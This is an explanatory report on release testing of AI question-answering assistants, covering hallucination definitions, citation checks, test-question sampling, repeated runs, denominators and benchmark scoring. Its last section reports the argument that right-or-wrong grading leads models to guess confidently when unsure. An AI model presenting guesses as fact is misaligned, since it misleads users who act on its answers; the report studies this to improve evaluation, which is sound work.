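# Evaluating the quality of AI-generated answers for release: hallucination rates, citation accuracy and reviewer agreement

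## What is measured and what the release decision needs

Many organisations now answer questions from customers, staff or the public with the help of a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. Developers often switch to a newer model, reword its instructions or add documents, and any of these changes can alter answers to unrelated questions. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed one marketing assistant through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough to release to users.

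Evaluation for release is the testing that informs the release decision, and it commonly uses three measurements. Reviewers count the false or unsupported statements in a sample of answers and judge how much harm each could do. They also check whether the sources cited in the answers support the text. The third measurement is how much the reviewers agree when they judge the same answers.

### From a question to an answer with citations

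In an invented example, a pension provider's assistant answers members' questions from the provider's own documents, such as scheme rules, guides and forms. A member asks how much notice she must give to change her retirement date. A language model on its own would have to answer from what it retained in training, which may include the rules of many other schemes but hardly anything about this one. The assistant therefore searches the provider's documents before writing an answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

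Before any member asks a question, engineers cut the documents into passages, and a program converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages of similar meaning. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and picks the few passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Simpler systems match keywords instead, and some combine the two methods. The language model then receives the question, the selected passages and an instruction to answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, describes this as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting.

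A model can add citations as it writes, putting the label of a passage after each sentence, or a separate step can look for a matching passage once the text is finished. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) is named after these two methods. In both, software produces the citation, so its presence is not evidence that anyone has compared the passage with the sentence.

Errors can enter at every step. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool retrieved a real case, probably because the text resembled the question: the plaintiff's name was Luther and the word "judge" appeared often. The reply credited the opinion to Wilgarten in one sentence and implied in the next that a Judge Ellis had written it, when the actual author was a third judge. The search failed first and the writing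 then added more errors, yet the citation led to a genuine court document.

An answer can still be wrong when the search finds the right source. Magesh and colleagues warn that where a special rule conflicts with a general one, a model may follow the general rule even when it has been given the special one, because the general rule appeared far more often in its training text. A model could make this error when answering a question about a pension scheme with an unusual notice period.

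### Groundedness and factual accuracy

Reviewers can check an answer claim by claim, where a claim is one checkable statement of fact. "You must give three months' notice, using the retirement form" contains two claims, the length of the notice and the form. A reply that makes no claim about the question, because the assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know, is an abstention. An abstention leaves the member without help, but it can still be the right reply, for instance when no document covers the question. For questions that rested on a false premise, Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

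A claim is factually accurate if it is true, whatever its source. An answer is grounded if the supplied documents support everything it says, whether or not it is true. Suppose the pension scheme's rules currently require three months' notice. The answer to the member's question could then fall into any of these cases.

| Case | What the search supplied | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | The current guide, which gives three months | Three months |
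| True but unsupported | A page on death benefits, with nothing about notice | Three months |
| False but faithful to a bad source | An old guide, still in the collection, which gives one month | One month |
| False and unsupported | The current guide, which gives three months | Six weeks |

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the material it should rest on does not support. By this definition, only an answer that is both true and supported is free of hallucination. A correct answer still counts as an error if the search supplied a page on death benefits that doesn't support it. This member comes to no harm, but the model reached the right figure from its training or by luck, and the member has no document to check it against. The next time the search fails, the model may give a member the wrong answer.

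The one-month answer needs a different fix, because the model followed its instructions and the error came from an old guide left in the document collection. A better model would repeat the same figure. A reviewer who compares answers only with the supplied passages would also miss the error, so someone has to check the claim against the current rules.

This also happens in practice. In another reply that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion decision that the United States Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The reply cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey*. *Reynolds* was real and had not been overturned, so a lawyer who checked only those two things would have found nothing wrong. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are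 harder to spot.

Published work does not use these words consistently, so comparing figures requires checking the definitions first. Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if it makes valid references to the law that governs the question, so they class an answer that faithfully uses an unsuitable source as "misgrounded". They note that computer scientists generally use "grounded" to mean adhering to the supplied documents, whatever their quality, which is the sense given above.

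The meaning of "hallucination" is even less settled. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, observe that the field has no agreed operational definition. Theirs covers statements without qualifying language that an expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified, and they count a statement with no source as unverified. Magesh and colleagues treat a correct answer without a citation as incomplete, so a true but uncited sentence would count as a hallucination only under the first definition. Companies have used the word more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve it for made-up cases, statutes and regulations, which would exclude the *Casey* error.

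### What an unchecked answer can cost

A German case from 2026 involves Google's AI Overviews, which have much the same design as the pension assistant. They search the web and write a summary, with links, above the ordinary search results. That January, a search for a German publishing house together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an overview stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and connecting it with companies that ran subscription traps.

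No such connection existed. According to the written judgment, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, none of the linked pages made the connection either, and the first source was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher. The publisher's lawyer complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still brought up a similar text.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted most of the injunction sought by the two plaintiffs, a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google may not repeat the statements, or it faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it must pay 80 percent of the court fees. Google had argued that informed users know not to trust such summaries blindly and can follow the links. The court rejected this argument, treating the overview as Google's own statement and pointing out that Google could have compared the text with its sources. Vetrugno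 (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and says the theory of liability is new.

The ruling is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal, so it would be unwise to treat the ruling as settled law, even in Germany. Regulators elsewhere have taken a similar line on responsibility. In November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission told businesses that existing fair trading law makes them answerable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). Buying the chatbot from an outside provider is no defence. The guidance covers, for example, a chatbot that promises a refund policy the firm does not offer.

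### What the decision-maker learns from each measurement

The candidate version is the new version being considered for release. Promotion means moving a version from testing into use. A release gate is a rule that the candidate must satisfy before promotion. The rule is fixed in advance because a team that has worked on a version for weeks can usually find a reason to discount a disappointing figure.

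A gate can have more than two outcomes. Maiorano's can promote a version, hold it for engineers to examine, or roll it back. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that can promote, block, send the case to manual review or return "not evaluable". They added the last outcome because an average of the available results does not distinguish a version that did badly from one that could not be measured.

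The decision-maker can use the hallucination count to estimate how often users would meet a false or unsupported statement, provided the test questions resemble the ones users ask. The count alone is a poor measure of harm, because an out-of-date form name and a wrong deadline for a pension transfer each count as one hallucination, though only the wrong deadline could cost a member money. Reviewers therefore grade each error as critical, major or minor, according to the harm it could do.

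The citation check tests whether a member who follows the link will find the claim there. This is narrower than checking groundedness. If the search supplied five passages and only one supports the claim, the claim is grounded, but a citation to any of the other four is wrong.

A report that the accounting firm KPMG published in October 2025, and later withdrew, illustrates what such a check can find. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* compared the likely sources of the report's 45 citations with the text. Twelve sources supported the claims, seven did so in part and 14 did not. GPTZero could not identify the other 12 with confidence. The report was about AI agents, but the agents in one cited source were human. GPTZero sells the checking tool it used. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), the extent of AI involvement in the report remains unconfirmed, but the mismatch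 between claims and sources would be a problem for readers whoever wrote the text.

Hallucination rates and citation accuracy describe the product, while reviewer agreement describes the instrument used to measure it. Zeloni and colleagues use the phrase "measuring instrument" for a language model that scores answers, and it fits human reviewers equally well. If two reviewers read the same answers and one marks twice as many hallucinations as the other, the difference must come from the reviewers or their instructions. Perhaps one accepts a reasonable inference from a document while the other requires the document to state the claim explicitly. Until the organisation has dealt with this, a change in the hallucination count between two versions may reflect only a change of reviewers.

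High agreement therefore makes the other figures more usable, but it is not itself a reason to promote a candidate. Even then, reviewers can agree and be wrong. If both check the one-month answer against the same outdated guide, both will pass it. Some agreement will also arise by chance, which evaluators can correct for statistically.

### The pension provider's test

The pension provider tests a candidate version of its assistant on 400 questions, and the answers contain 2,000 claims. Reviewers judge the claims and resolve disagreements by discussion or by bringing in a further reviewer, a step called adjudication. After adjudication, 60 claims count as hallucinations, of which 6 are critical, 18 major and 36 minor. They occur in 48 answers, and each critical error is in a different answer.

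## Choosing the questions to test

The pension provider's count of 60 hallucinations depends partly on which 400 questions it asked. The same assistant would do better on a set full of requests for forms than on one full of questions about transfers and death benefits. Evaluators take questions from real traffic, experts and the failures of earlier versions, and write others to provoke errors. Each of these kinds of question supports a different conclusion.

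### Where the questions come from

The provider has a log of members' questions. If every question in it is equally likely to be selected, the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate members encounter, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. Staff should remove names and other personal details but otherwise keep the original wording, because real questions leave out context. The British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about travel insurance for people with medical conditions without saying that the questioner was in the UK. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all gave some information that was irrelevant there. Adding "in the UK" to the question would have hidden this fault.

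A random sample of logged questions may contain hardly any on a rare but serious matter, such as splitting a pension in a divorce. The log can also underrepresent topics that the old version handled poorly, such as pension transfers, because members may have stopped asking about them. A new product has no log, so its developers need another source of questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) used more than 22,000 artificial questions of the kind citizens ask, matched to answers on the British government's website. The consumer group Which? chose 15 questions on personal finance from search trends. Both methods produce plausible questions, but a product's users may ask them in quite different proportions.

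Experts can write questions on rare topics and record the correct answers before the assistant produces its own. Their questions show how the assistant handles the cases they thought of, but not how often such cases arise. The questions also need checking. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of simple questions they had written to test language models, and discarded 115 of the groups for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

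Engineers often keep the questions that earlier versions got wrong and test every later version on them. This is a good way to find out whether a known fault has come back, but it measures overall quality poorly because it leaves out the questions the assistant handled well. It can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose an assistant has a one in ten chance of failing each of 100 questions. On one run it will fail about ten. If engineers rerun the same version on those ten, it will fail about one, and the other nine faults will seem to have been fixed even though nothing changed.

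The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, also tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This selection explains the models' low first scores on the exam.

Traps are questions that invite a particular mistake. The most common kind contains a false premise, for example "Since I can take my pension at 50, which form do I need?" when the scheme's minimum age is 55. In September 2025 Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. One question referred to a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, when the allowance was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the error.

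Questions with false premises can change a result greatly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on same-day BBC news. Models that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the questions contained subtle false premises. The model that was best at spotting the false premises came second on accuracy, so reviewers should record separately whether the assistant noticed the mistake and whether it gave the right information. The test set also needs similar questions with true premises, because otherwise an assistant that disputed every premise would pass.

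The failure rate on questions built on false claims is a poor estimate of how often chatbots err in ordinary use. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. To estimate the share of all chatbot answers that are false, an evaluator would also need to know how often users' questions rest on a false claim and how often the chatbots err on other questions.

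### Sampling by topic and reweighting

An organisation may want to test many questions on its most dangerous topics and also estimate how often users meet an error. It can do both by dividing its traffic into groups, called strata, sampling each stratum separately, and then weighting each stratum's results by its share of traffic.

Take a separate invented test of 1,000 questions. Half concern critical topics, which make up only 5% of traffic.

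| Topics | Share of traffic | Questions tested | Answers with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5% | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| All others | 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The raw error rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5.0%. Users would meet errors less often than that, because they seldom ask about the critical topics. To estimate their experience, the evaluator multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

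0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 0.4% + 1.9% = 2.3%

The extra critical questions were still worth asking because a simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 50 critical questions and perhaps four errors on them, too few to conclude much about the critical topics.

Reweighting can reverse a comparison. Suppose a candidate version has an error rate of 4% on critical topics and 3% on the others. Its raw rate of 3.5% looks better than the current version's 5.0%, but its traffic-weighted rate of 3.05% is worse than the current 2.3%. Users would see more errors overall but half as many on the topics where errors do most harm. An average can't show whether that tradeoff is acceptable, so the decision-maker should see the rate for each stratum as well as the weighted total.

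The correction works only if the shares of traffic are right, and these can change during the year, for instance when a pension provider sends out annual statements and members ask about the figures. The correction also doesn't fix biased selection within a stratum. If experts filled the critical half with the hardest questions they could think of, 8% would be too high an estimate for critical topics in general.

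It is usually better to report results on adversarial questions separately than to include them in the average. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on American elections, using 15 ordinary questions and five adversarial ones for each state. Pooling the results would give an error rate that depended on ISD's choice to make a quarter of the questions adversarial.

### Single questions and long conversations

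Most test sets consist of single questions, which are easy to sample and mark. But members often ask several questions in a row, and later answers depend on earlier ones. If a member says in her first message that she has left the scheme, the assistant must still take account of that in its sixth answer. If the assistant gives the wrong notice period at the start, it may later use that period to calculate a date.

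Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of an error, a conversation of ten answers would have an 18% chance of at least one. The evaluator should therefore say whether a rate refers to answers or to conversations. Evaluators should also sample with care, because drawing individual messages at random makes a conversation with 20 messages 20 times as likely to appear as one with a single message.

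Old conversations are awkward to replay because the member's second message responded to the old version's first answer. If the candidate answers differently, the next message may no longer make sense. One solution is to give the candidate the real conversation up to a certain point and judge only its next answer. This keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't test how the candidate's own mistakes affect its later answers. Alternatively, a tester or a second language model can play the member. The conversation then develops naturally, but the results vary more between runs.

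### Asking each question several times

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If the assistant gets the notice period wrong one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault, five runs have a 33% chance, and ten runs have an 11% chance.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact used this kind of repetition in its 2026 benchmark. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, or about 70 answers per question from each chatbot. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five chatbots. The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October and covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff assessed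 the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is worded differently, so an answer can be reworded and still count as consistent.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Models also repeatedly gave out-of-date information and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole UK. Asking the same question repeatedly would not be enough to expose these faults, since a chatbot can give the same outdated figure every day. The benchmark also cannot show how often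 the public gets a wrong answer, because it has only 22 questions and fact-checkers selected them.

Daily testing doesn't separate changes caused by the model's randomness from those caused by a product update or a new page in the search results. An evaluator can tell them apart by asking each question several times on one day and doing the same on a later day. Variation within a day points to randomness, while a shift between the two days suggests that the system or its sources have changed.

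Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, tests whether models are right every time on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Kelly and colleagues at Google arranged 544 questions in groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different order of clauses. They asked 18 models each question six times.

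The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times. On this score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The calculation shows why the two figures differ so much. If a model got *c* of its six recorded answers to a question right, the chance that four of the six, drawn at random, are all correct is

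C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. With six correct answers the chance is 1, and with five it is 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues then multiply the chances for the four questions in the group. A model that answers three questions perfectly and misses the fourth once in six tries has 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%, but its strict score for the group is only 33%.

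Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions it answered correctly only some of the time, which a single run could easily miss. The questions came in groups of four, with small changes of wording within each group. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one question. A test with one wording per question would often have passed these models on a skill they did not reliably have.

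These percentages do not apply to a pension assistant, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Their method is still useful for text. The provider could ask each critical question five times, using two or three wordings, and report both the average error rate and the share of questions answered correctly every time. However, the provider would learn more about how the assistant handles members' questions in general by asking 500 different questions once than by asking 100 questions five times.

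### Leakage, held-back questions and renewal

A test loses its value if its questions have been used to train or adjust the system. Public test questions can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. Questions can also leak inside the organisation. If the assistant gets the question about retirement notice wrong, an engineer may add "the notice period is three months" to its instructions. The assistant then answers that question correctly, but it may be no better at finding any other notice period.

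An assistant that searches the web can also find the answers to test questions. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. Some chatbots gave correct answers a few days later, often citing the article Full Fact had since published on the subject. This helps anyone asking about the same claim, but it is not evidence that the chatbot would handle the next false claim better.

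The usual protection is a held-back set of questions that the people building the system never see. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. An organisation can do the same on a smaller scale, with one set for daily development and another for release decisions. If the candidate does much better on the development set than on a held-back set drawn in the same way, engineers have probably tuned it to the development questions. A held-back set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time a team sees a score and changes the system in response, the team learns a little about what the set contains.

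Test sets also need updating because facts change. Which? found Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoting capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and a test set with an old reference answer would have marked those rates correct. The most thorough remedy is to write new questions continually. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* used 150 new questions a day for 14 days, each from that day's news. Few organisations could keep that up, and scores from different days are not directly comparable because the questions differ.

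Results become harder to compare even when questions are only added to a set, as they were to Maiorano's during 38 test runs. Running the current version and the candidate on the same new questions solves this. Suppose the current version had an error rate of 4% on the old set and has 6% on the new one, evidently because the new questions are harder. A candidate with 5% on the new set is therefore doing better than the current version, although it might look worse beside last year's 4%. Keeping some of the old questions in each new set provides a further check if their reference answers are still correct.

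This requires the old version to still be available, which it may not be if an organisation rents its model from another company. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but had to leave it out of the main test, because by then Google had retired it and was sending requests to its successor. An organisation should therefore run both versions on a new set of questions while it still can, and keep the answers.

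## Counting hallucinations

The pension provider now has 400 answers to its test questions. To calculate the hallucination rate, reviewers split each answer into claims, discard anything that can't be checked, compare the remaining claims with the documents, label each one, and divide the number of hallucinations by a total. Choices at any step can change the rate, and the choice of total usually changes it most.

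### From an answer to a rate

Suppose the assistant gives this reply to the member who wants to change her retirement date:

"This is a big decision, so you may want to take your time. You need to give three months' notice using the retirement form, which you can download from the members' website. You can cancel the change at any time before your first payment."

The first sentence is advice, so the reviewer discards it. The rest contains four claims.

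| Claim | What the reviewer finds in the documents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She must give three months' notice | Three months, in the current guide | Supported |
| She must use the retirement form | The same form, in the current guide | Supported |
| The form is on the members' website | Nothing about where to get the form | Not found |
| She can cancel until the first payment | A limit of 14 days after sending the form | Contradicted |

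An unsupported statement counts as a hallucination even if it is true, so this answer has two hallucinations in four claims. Recording the two labels separately is still useful. The form may well be on the website, and if so, the provider only needs to add a document that says so. But the claim about cancelling is wrong and could lead the member to miss her chance to change her mind.

Reviewers sometimes mistakenly discard a claim because they can't find anything about it. Greetings, advice and opinions are uncheckable because no fact would make them false. The claim about the website is checkable but unsupported. If the reviewer had discarded it, the answer would have had one hallucination in three claims.

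Reviewers also need a rule for hedged statements such as "You will probably need the retirement form". The definition by Norman and colleagues would exclude this one because it covers only statements without qualifying language. For a pension provider, it is safer to include such claims and judge them with their hedges, since members are likely to act on them anyway.

Reviewers must also check the claims against the current scheme rules, in case the supplied passages are out of date. This second check takes longer and may need a pensions specialist, but it is faster if experts wrote down the correct answer before the test.

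### FActScore and SAFE

Evaluators largely took this way of scoring from Min and colleagues' *FActScore* (2023), a method for checking long texts such as biographies. A paragraph about a person usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the paragraph, or even on one sentence, loses information. FActScore instead uses atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score for a text *y* is

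f(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that the knowledge source supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*)

The knowledge source is the collection of documents the evaluator has chosen to trust. A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the questions it answers. A model can therefore raise its score by declining difficult questions, and it can also do so by writing fewer facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision (the share of stated facts that are supported), not how much of the relevant information the text contains.

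*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. None of these holds for the pension provider, because its reviewers can disagree about inferences, its errors differ in seriousness, and its documents include an old guide that conflicts with the current one. The provider can still use the method, but it must first decide which document prevails, and it must grade the seriousness of errors separately.

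SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaces the fixed knowledge source with web searches. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones, and searches Google to label the rest as supported or not supported. *FactAlign* (2024) adapted the procedure to search Wikipedia instead, to save money. The two methods' counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93, but for unsupported facts the correlation was only 0.82. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter more for the error counts, which release decisions depend on.

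SAFE also comes with a score that rewards completeness. F1@100 combines precision with recall, which here means the number of supported facts divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1:

F1@100 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 20 supported facts and no errors has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 33%. An answer with 80 supported facts and 20 unsupported ones scores 80%. That ranking may suit this test, which asks for as much detail as possible, but it would be a poor guide for a member who asked about one notice period and received 20 unsupported statements with the answer.

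### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can remove their context. Suppose the assistant writes, "If you joined before 2006, you can retire at 55." If a person or program extracts only "You can retire at 55", the claim is false for most members, and the reviewer marks a correct answer as a hallucination. A reviewer can also mark an unsupported claim as correct. If the answer says of transfers, "It takes six weeks", that claim may match a sentence in the guide about address changes. Each claim should therefore keep its conditions, with "it" and "this" replaced by what they refer to. Reviewers should also see the full answer.

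Merged claims can inflate the hallucination rate. "You must give three months' notice, using the retirement form, and send it to the Leeds office" contains three claims. If only the office is wrong and the splitter leaves the sentence whole, the reviewer records one hallucination in one claim instead of one in three. Merging can also hide errors, because a sentence with two false claims counts as one hallucination.

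Trivial claims make a system look better by lowering its hallucination rate. "Your pension provides an income in retirement" is checkable, true and of no use to the member. If the provider's splitter extracted one such claim from every answer, the test would have 2,400 claims instead of 2,000, and the same 60 hallucinations would give a rate of 2.5% instead of 3.0%. A system can also lower its rate by padding its answers with such claims.

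An answer can be split into claims in more than one way, so a hallucination rate per claim means little without the splitting rules. The provider should use the same rules for answers from the current version and the candidate, preferably without telling the person or program doing the splitting which version wrote each answer.

### The denominator

The provider's 60 hallucinations are 3.0% of the 2,000 claims. They occur in 48 of the 400 answers, or 12.0%. A supplier would probably prefer to quote the 3.0%, but the 12.0% is more relevant to a member who asks one question, because it is the chance that her answer contains a hallucination.

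Converting exactly between the rate per claim and the rate per answer requires knowing how the hallucinations cluster within answers. The answers contain five claims on average. If every answer had exactly five and each claim had an independent 3% chance of being a hallucination, 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure is lower because some answers contain several hallucinations. If all 60 hallucinations had been in separate answers, the rate per answer would have been 15.0%.

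FActScore uses another kind of average. It scores each answer and then averages the scores, so short answers count as much as long ones. If one answer has a single false claim and another has nine true ones, their scores are 0% and 100%. The average is 50%, although 90% of the claims are true.

Abstentions make the choice even harder. Suppose two systems are given the same 1,000 short-answer questions, and each answer can be marked right or wrong.

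| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 850 |
| Wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 14% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 67% |

The systems tie on the share of all questions, and Y is slightly better on the share of answers given. X looks far better on the last line, which measures how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right one. X does so one time in four, and Y two times in three. This is useful for describing how a system behaves, but users who ask these questions would receive 100 wrong answers from either system, and 250 more right ones from Y.

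The ratio can also rise when a system improves. If X learned the answers to 200 of the questions it abstained on, it would have 800 right answers, 100 wrong answers and 100 abstentions. Its ratio would double to 50%, although the number of wrong answers would stay the same.

### AA-Omniscience

One of the most widely quoted hallucination rates of 2026 is a ratio of this kind. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and the models must answer from memory, without searching. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination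 rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The benchmark also has a Net Score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. X would score 50 and Y would score 75, so Y would rank above X despite a much higher hallucination rate.

The same reversal occurs between real models. In the table, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 and the last column were calculated from the published scores. The other figures come from the leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026).

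| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The two Gemini models are lowest on both measures, although Argon answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

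OpenAI's latest models have high rates too. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more wrong answers, because the rate also rises when a model correctly answers questions on which it used to abstain.

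Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon conflict. Artificial Analysis reported 11% in October, but Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2% in November. Both figures are for version 1.1 of the benchmark, so the questions didn't change. The difference probably comes from the reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The October figure was for the high setting, and Artificial Analysis lists 4% for the medium one, but Voss doesn't say which setting the 4.2% figure is for.

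Voss also writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which most readers would take to mean 4.2% of questions. According to the article, the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The ratio applies only to the rest, which are at most 55% of the total, so the model would have answered no more than about 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, mainly by removing ones that most models had come to answer correctly, and warns against comparing the scores directly with earlier ones. When the original version launched, Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort each answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about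 half.

A low ratio is not evidence that a model knows much. On one leaderboard for the original version, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest ratio, which Artificial Analysis put at 1%.

The ratio can also make a combined score fall when a system improves. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. System Y would earn 8.5 points for the first and 1.67 for the second, or 10.17 in total. If it correctly answered ten questions on which it had previously abstained, its accuracy points would rise to 8.6, but its hallucination rate would rise from 67% to 71% and its total would fall to 10.03. An organisation that builds a release gate from several measures should check how small changes like this one affect the total before relying on it.

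### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still guess. They compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. A student who doesn't know a date may as well guess, since a blank is certain to earn nothing.

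Kalai and colleagues' argument has two parts, and the first explains how the errors arise. During its initial training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in this text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer the ones it has not learned. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A notice period in one pension scheme's rules is a similar sort of fact.

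The other part is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine Model A, which indicates uncertainty and never hallucinates, and Model B, which is similar but always guesses when unsure. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B scores higher on any test that gives no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to select B. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

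Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of the main benchmarks than add more hallucination tests. Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. Let *t* be this confidence threshold, and let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

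*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. At the threshold, where *p* = *t*, the model should be indifferent between answering and abstaining, so

*t* − (1 − *t*)*k* = 0, which gives *k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

With this penalty, a model maximises its expected score by answering only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience Net Score. It rises to 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

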